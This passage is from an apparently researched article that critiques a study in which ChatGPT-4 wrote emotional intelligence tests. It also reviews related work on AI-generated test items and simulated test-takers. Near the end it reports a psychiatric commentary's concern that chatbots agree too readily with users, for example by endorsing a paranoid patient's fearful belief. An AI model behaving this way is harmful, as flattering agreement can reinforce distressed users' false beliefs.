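| GECo Regulation | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.76 to 0.99 |
| GECo Management | 0.42 | 0.91 | 0.49 to 1 |

Only GECo Regulation has a reasonably narrow interval. The intervals for GECo Management and GEMOK-Blends overlap so much that the true values could be the same, even though the results look very different. Moss's method also assumes roughly symmetric scores, and so many people scored near the top of the generated STEM that its figure is especially doubtful.

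The corrected values may also be too high, because alpha may underestimate the reliability of the other tests too. *Assessing professionalism in mental health clinicians* reported alphas of 0.45 and 0.38 for two forms of a situational judgment test, but scores on both forms predicted ratings of professionalism. In Schlegel's study, participants took the original and ChatGPT-4 versions of a test in one session, so anyone who was tired or careless probably did worse on both. That would raise the correlation even if the two versions measured different skills.

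The generated tests therefore seem to measure something related to what the originals measure. The study can't show how closely they match, except perhaps for GECo Regulation.

### Correlations with other tests

The study assessed construct validity by correlating each version with the second emotional intelligence test and with vocabulary. The table lists the original's correlation first, then the generated version's.

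| Test | With the other emotional intelligence test | With vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| STEM, short form | 0.26 / 0.12 | −0.01 / −0.12 |
| STEU, short form | 0.45 / 0.38 | 0.37 / 0.28 |
| GEMOK-Blends | 0.20 / 0.14 | 0.18 / 0.07 |
| GECo Regulation | 0.18 / 0.18 | 0.25 / 0.21 |
| GECo Management | 0.50 / 0.33 | 0.39 / 0.23 |
| Pooled | 0.32 / 0.24 | 0.24 / 0.14 |

None of the individual differences was significant, but the studies were too small for this to mean much. Schlegel and colleagues calculated that the GECo Management study had only a 35% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.16, the difference it found for vocabulary. They also judged the pooled evidence inconclusive. The pooled differences of 0.09 and 0.11 are small, but the true differences could exceed the limit of 0.15.

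The original test, though, had the higher correlation in nine of the ten comparisons and tied in the tenth. The ten results are not independent, because each participant contributed to both columns, but a pattern this consistent is still hard to dismiss.

The pooled analysis also seems to have been less sensitive than it could have been. The published statistics match a calculation that treats the two versions as taken by different people. In their equivalence test for internal consistency, the researchers used *compare_cor*, a function described on its manual page as a tool for comparing independent studies. But the same people took both versions, which makes the difference between two correlations easier to detect.

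The comparisons within each study did allow for this. Their Z values express each gap relative to its uncertainty. Adding the five Z values for each test and dividing by √5 gives 2.16 for vocabulary (p of about 0.03) and 1.84 for the other emotional intelligence test (p of about 0.07). This recalculation is rough, and the equivalence tests would still fail. But a real loss of validity looks more likely than the published analysis suggests, at least for vocabulary.

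A simple explanation for the weaker correlation with vocabulary is that some of ChatGPT-4's items were too easy, too hard or badly keyed, which weakens a test's correlation with everything else. The weaker correlation could also mean that the items depended less on reading skill, which would be an improvement. But we would then expect the correlation with the other emotional intelligence test to hold steady or rise, and it fell on four of the five tests.

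The original tests' correlations do not set a very high standard. The original STEM did not correlate with vocabulary, and it correlated at only 0.18 with the original GECo Regulation, although both tests are supposed to measure how well people handle emotions. GECo Regulation covers the test-taker's own emotions and the STEM covers other people's, so the two skills may be less closely related than the shared label suggests.

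### How varied the scenarios were

A test of emotional intelligence should cover many kinds of situation. If half the scenarios are about a rude boss, the scores will partly reflect how well people deal with rude bosses. To measure item diversity, the researchers had participants sort scenarios from the same version of a test into piles of similar ones. They could use up to 12 piles, and the researchers asked them to use as few as possible but as many as seemed right. More piles meant more varied scenarios.

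On average, participants made 6.87 piles for the original tests and 6.44 for the generated ones (*d* = 0.21). The difference is less than half a pile, but it is statistically significant. It was also significant on three individual tests:

- **GECo Regulation:** 7.41 piles for the original and 6.27 for the generated version
- **GEMOK-Blends:** 7.49 and 6.84
- **GECo Management:** 6.36 and 5.84

The STEM and the STEU showed almost no difference, and they were the two tests for which ChatGPT-4 wrote the fewest items and the shortest scenarios. Its stories may become less varied when it has to write 20 or more detailed ones from a single prompt, but with five tests this is only a guess.

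The largest gap, on GECo Regulation, may be partly due to the layout of the screen. By mistake, participants had 24 boxes instead of 12 when they sorted the original scenarios. Schlegel and colleagues excluded the ten people who made more than 12 piles, but the extra boxes may have encouraged others to make more piles too. The other two significant gaps don't have this problem, so ChatGPT-4's scenarios probably were somewhat more repetitive, at least on those tests.

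## What Schlegel concluded about AI in test development

Schlegel and colleagues conclude that models like ChatGPT-4 can be powerful tools for developing psychological tests, especially tests about emotions. ChatGPT-4 produced five complete tests from a few prompts, which replaced the usual interviews and item writing, and the researchers call the tests' statistical quality "generally acceptable". They point out that this was true even for GECo Management and GEMOK-Blends, which have complicated formats.

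GECo Management is the better example, since participants found the generated GEMOK-Blends much harder and less clear than the original. ChatGPT-4 needed few prompts, but it was building on original tests that had taken people a lot of work. The study doesn't show how much time a model would save on a test with no earlier version.

The researchers consider ChatGPT-4 useful for writing an initial pool of items, but say it cannot replace the pilot and validation studies in which developers improve or drop bad items. They suspect that bad items in the ChatGPT-4 tests explain why the original tests did slightly better on construct validity. Someone could check this by dropping the worst items and giving the rest to new participants, since reusing the same participants would inflate the result.

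*Can Large Language Models reason about emotions like humans?*, the researchers' post about their study, suggests that models could also write training scenarios for particular fields, such as healthcare or hospitality, for people to discuss. This is less demanding than writing a test because a scenario that everyone finds easy can still start a good discussion, though a bad "best answer" would still mislead people.

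### What Schlegel told the press

In the University of Geneva press release, Schlegel says the generated tests "proved to be as reliable, clear and realistic as the original tests". Participants rated the generated tests slightly higher on average for clarity and realism, so that part of her claim is fair overall, but it is wrong for GEMOK-Blends.

"Reliable" is harder to defend, because Cronbach's alpha for the generated tests ranged from 0.11 to 0.94. The paper's abstract also lists internal consistency, along with clarity and realism, among the properties that "were not statistically equivalent".

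Their own post is closer to the press release than to the paper. In the post, they describe the two sets of tests as similar in reliability and validity and say that ChatGPT-4 can generate "diverse and valid content with minimal input". In the paper, however, they call the evidence on validity inconclusive and report that the generated scenarios were less diverse. A press quote is too short to include confidence intervals, but a company that read only the press quote could easily think these tests were ready to use.

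### Other tests written by AI

An earlier study with an older model had a similar result. In *Creating a Psychological Test in a Few Seconds*, Krumm, Thiel and colleagues had ChatGPT-3.5 write situational judgment items about gregariousness, the tendency to seek out company. Personality items like these have no right answers, and each option indicates more or less of the trait. Answers from 419 participants to all 11 items fitted the intended statistical model poorly, but a reduced set of eight items fitted acceptably.

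In *Automatic Item Generation for Personality Situational Judgment Tests with Large Language Models*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report that ChatGPT's test had an internal consistency of 0.82, compared with 0.68 for a test written by people. The two tests correlated about equally with self-rated gregariousness, at 0.64 and 0.69. So most of ChatGPT's first draft was good, but researchers needed answers from real test takers to find out which items to drop.

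*AI as a Partner in Assessment*, a preprint about test items on emotion regulation, is closer to Schlegel's subject. The researchers had ERNIE 4.0, a Chinese language model, write some items from scratch and adapt others from existing examples. Experts rated the items, and the researchers tested them on 93 psychology students and 184 people from the general population. The items written from scratch were as good as existing tests or better, while the adapted ones had some weaknesses. This suggests that a model may not need a whole existing test to work from, although ChatGPT-4 had one in Schlegel's study.

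Li and colleagues ran the most detailed of these studies. They had GPT-4 write eight items for each of five personality traits and gave all 40, unedited, to 443 people. They later had ChatGPT-5 write 200 items for the same traits, but only experts assessed those. The expert rating in the table shows how much the experts agreed that the situations were necessary for measuring the trait, and the usual minimum is 0.70.

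| Trait | Expert rating of ChatGPT-5's items | Cronbach's alpha, GPT-4's items | Correlation with a retest after two weeks, GPT-4's items | Correlation with a standard questionnaire, GPT-4's items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-consciousness | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| Gregariousness | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Openness to ideas | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Compliance | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.36 |
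| Self-discipline | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.44 |

Compliance was the weakest trait for both models. GPT-4's compliance items correlated at 0.36 with the questionnaire's compliance scale but at 0.39 with its scales for gregariousness and openness to ideas. The questionnaire's compliance scale had an alpha of only 0.58, which may partly explain the weak result.

The experts' ratings poorly predicted how reliable the scales for the other traits would be. They rated the openness items highest, but people's openness scores were the least stable over two weeks. They rated the gregariousness items below the minimum, but that scale had the highest alpha. The comparison is loose because different models wrote the two sets of items, but the results are still a reason to try items out on people even after experts have approved them.

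Emotional intelligence tests are also difficult because the model has to write wrong answers that are tempting but really wrong. Sommer and Arendasy (2025), in *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation*, review AI-written items for cognitive ability tests, which have the same difficulty. (Markus Sommer, of the University of Graz, is not Schlegel's co-author Nils Sommer.) In one study they describe, GPT-4's clinical reasoning questions were generally easier than those by human writers and distinguished less well between test-takers, because more of the wrong answers failed to work as alternatives. The same probably happened with ChatGPT-4's version of the STEM.

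Sommer and Arendasy also found that AI-written items often have more than one correct answer, even when researchers use elaborate prompts. They therefore want experts to review every item before test-takers see it. In the studies they cover, developers discarded between 1% and 43% of items after expert review. They still think the method is faster than having people write everything, but note that few researchers have collected data on how the items work in practice.

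### Can software do the pilot study?

Checking items by hand can take nearly as much work as writing them. Russell-Lasalandra, Christensen and Golino (2026), in *Generative psychometrics via AI-GENIE*, cite a project in which four psychologists went through thousands of items by GPT-2 and kept fewer than 100. Their own program, AI-GENIE, does much of the sorting before any person answers a question:

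1. A language model writes a large pool of items.
2. Another model converts each item into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
3. The program removes items that mean nearly the same thing, such as "I thrive in large gatherings" and "I enjoy social events with lots of people".
4. It sorts the remaining items into groups, repeats this many times on resampled data and removes items that keep changing groups.

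In one example, this reduced 320 personality items to 181. The researchers also made five short questionnaires, each with items from a different model, and gave them to 4,964 people in the US. For three of the questionnaires, people's answers grouped the items exactly into the five intended traits. Of the other two, one had a single misplaced item and one had two.

AI-GENIE might have removed some of the repetitive scenarios from GECo Regulation. But it wouldn't have revealed that the STEM was too easy, because the meaning of an item doesn't show how many people will get it right. AI-GENIE also can't detect a wrong answer key. Russell-Lasalandra and colleagues tested AI-GENIE on self-rating statements, which have no key, and they say it checks only a test's internal structure.

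They also repeat the standard advice to start with up to five times as many items as the final test needs, which would have helped Schlegel's team. The team asked ChatGPT-4 for exactly as many as it needed. Asking for 90 STEM items instead of 18 would have taken little extra effort, and the team could then have used a pilot study to pick the best 18.

Another possible shortcut is to use a language model to simulate test-takers. Song and Hong (2026) tried this in *Can Large Language Model–Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* with 14 survey questions about computer and smartphone skills. They compared answers from 6,245 Korean adults with those from 1,300 simulated people of matching age, sex, education and region. They used a Rasch model, which puts people and items on one scale to show whether the items are too easy or too hard for the respondents.

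The simulated answers had a Cronbach's alpha of about 0.94, almost as high as that of the real answers. But the simulated sample lacked people with poor skills. Real people answered "not at all" to 21.5% of the computer questions, compared with 0.2% for simulated people. A developer who relied on the simulation would have added only harder questions, although the real sample also needed easier ones.

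More background information helped only a little. Even when Song and Hong told the model that a person hadn't used the internet in the past month, it chose "not at all" for 17% of the computer questions, while real people in that position chose it for 78%.

Song and Hong tested one model on one self-rating survey, so the result may not apply directly to emotional intelligence tests. But there is good reason to expect the same problem there, because the six models in Schlegel's study got far more items right than people did. A model would therefore have to be good at imitating people who make mistakes. Items that were harder for people also tended to be harder for the models, with a correlation of 0.46 across 105 items. That could help with a rough first sorting of items by difficulty, but it leaves about four-fifths of the variation in difficulty unexplained.

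Villarreal-Zegarra, Paredes-Gonzales and García-Serna (2026) reach a similar conclusion in their review, *Psychometric applications of generative artificial intelligence*. They think simulated test-takers may help catch obviously bad items, but they want developers to base the final test on data from the people it is meant for. They also warn that items can sound right but not work together, as with ChatGPT-4's STEU, which was clear and realistic but inconsistent.

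Overall, these studies support the cautious practical claim that Schlegel and her colleagues make. Several models have written usable test items, but nobody has yet found a good substitute for trying the items out on people.

### Other cultures and newer models

Schlegel and colleagues warn that their results may not apply outside Western countries. The original tests come from Australia and Switzerland, and ChatGPT-4 was trained mostly on Western text. Cultures differ in how people express and control emotions, so the best answer in one country may be a poor one in another. The participants all came from the US and the UK, so the study could not detect such differences.

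Even within one country, the best answer can depend on who is asking. For *The Personalization Trap* (2025), a study of how stored information about users affects models' emotional reasoning, nine annotators checked the STEU and an adapted STEM for questions whose answers might reasonably vary with a person's background. The researchers then removed nine questions from each test, about a fifth of the total. A model that learns the format from these tests could easily write more questions with the same problem.

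Schlegel and colleagues also warn that it is hard to predict what items a later version of ChatGPT would write, because nobody can see how ChatGPT-4 arrives at its items. A later version might produce less varied scenarios. But they cite evidence that newer models do better on tests of understanding what other people believe, and they think the same could happen with emotions.

ChatGPT-4 is an old model by late 2026, so its mistakes are weak evidence of what current models can do. A newer model might well write harder STEM items or clearer GEMOK-Blends stories, but nobody seems to have repeated the study with one. The closest evidence comes from Li and colleagues, who found that experts gave ChatGPT-5's items an average rating of 0.71, compared with 0.76 for GPT-4's. The comparison is weak because the GPT-4 figure is based on only seven items.

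Anyone who repeats the study will also lack some details. Villarreal-Zegarra and colleagues ask researchers to report the model's exact version, its settings, the date and the prompts. Schlegel's team published the prompts but didn't say when ChatGPT-4 wrote the items or exactly which version of it they used.

### Does writing test items take understanding?

Schlegel and colleagues also say in their post that solving and building such tests reflects "a high level of conceptual understanding". In the press release, Mortillaro says the results reinforce the idea that these models have emotional knowledge and can reason about emotions. Schlegel and colleagues are more careful in the paper, where they write that ChatGPT can generate responses that are "consistent with accurate knowledge" of emotions.

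Schlegel and her colleagues distinguish affective empathy, feeling what someone else feels, from cognitive empathy, working out what someone feels and why. They claim only cognitive empathy for ChatGPT-4, and they think it is enough for many uses, such as giving advice or helping people feel heard.

The generated tests provide some evidence for this, because most of the scenarios were new and people's scores on them tended to match their scores on the originals. But the tests also have gaps, such as the vague GEMOK-Blends stories and a STEM that was far too easy. A human expert who made these mistakes would still understand a lot about emotions, but "a high level" seems too strong for this evidence. It is also hard to reconcile with the researchers' point that nobody knows how the model arrives at its answers.

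A bigger objection is that a model may write good items in a fixed format and still handle a live conversation badly. People in conversation leave things out, contradict themselves and react to what they hear, whereas a test item supplies the relevant facts and requires only one answer.

In *How Can We Make Supersmart Chatbots More Emotionally Intelligent?* (Psychiatric Times, 2026), Frances and Ruffalo, two academics in psychiatry, argue that emotional intelligence tests in general measure knowledge about emotions rather than behavior over time. They worry most that chatbots agree too readily. A good therapist accepts that a paranoid patient is frightened but gently questions the belief behind the fear, while a chatbot often endorses both.

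Frances and Ruffalo propose a test in which experienced therapists judge chatbots and human clinicians without knowing which is which. Both would talk to stand-ins for patients with realistic problems, and the chatbot would pass if it did at least as well as the clinicians. Frances and Ruffalo expect current chatbots to fail decisively, but their article is a commentary and they haven't run the test.

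*Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (2026) also casts doubt on a single general skill, because it found that the models' emotional intelligence is uneven across perception, cognition and interaction. To judge the models' replies, the researchers looked for an evaluator that would mark down answers that are "correct but formulaic", which people find stiff. A multiple-choice test would still give these answers full marks.

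Schlegel and colleagues concede that their tests may not capture real interactions, where feelings are often ambiguous and people have to read between the lines. They add that small changes to a prompt can disrupt a model's performance and that most studies look at single replies instead of long conversations. These limitations undercut the paper's claim that systems like ChatGPT-4 can reliably perform at their best in every interaction.

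The objection means that a good test score, or a well-written test, is weak evidence that a chatbot will treat an upset person well. ChatGPT-4 may still have knowledge about emotions, since people can also know the right thing to say and fail to say it in the moment.

Schlegel's team said in Science X's *Large language models excel at creating and solving emotional intelligence tests* (2025) that they next planned to study real-life emotional conversations and how well the models handle cultural differences. They do not seem to have published either study as of early December 2026.
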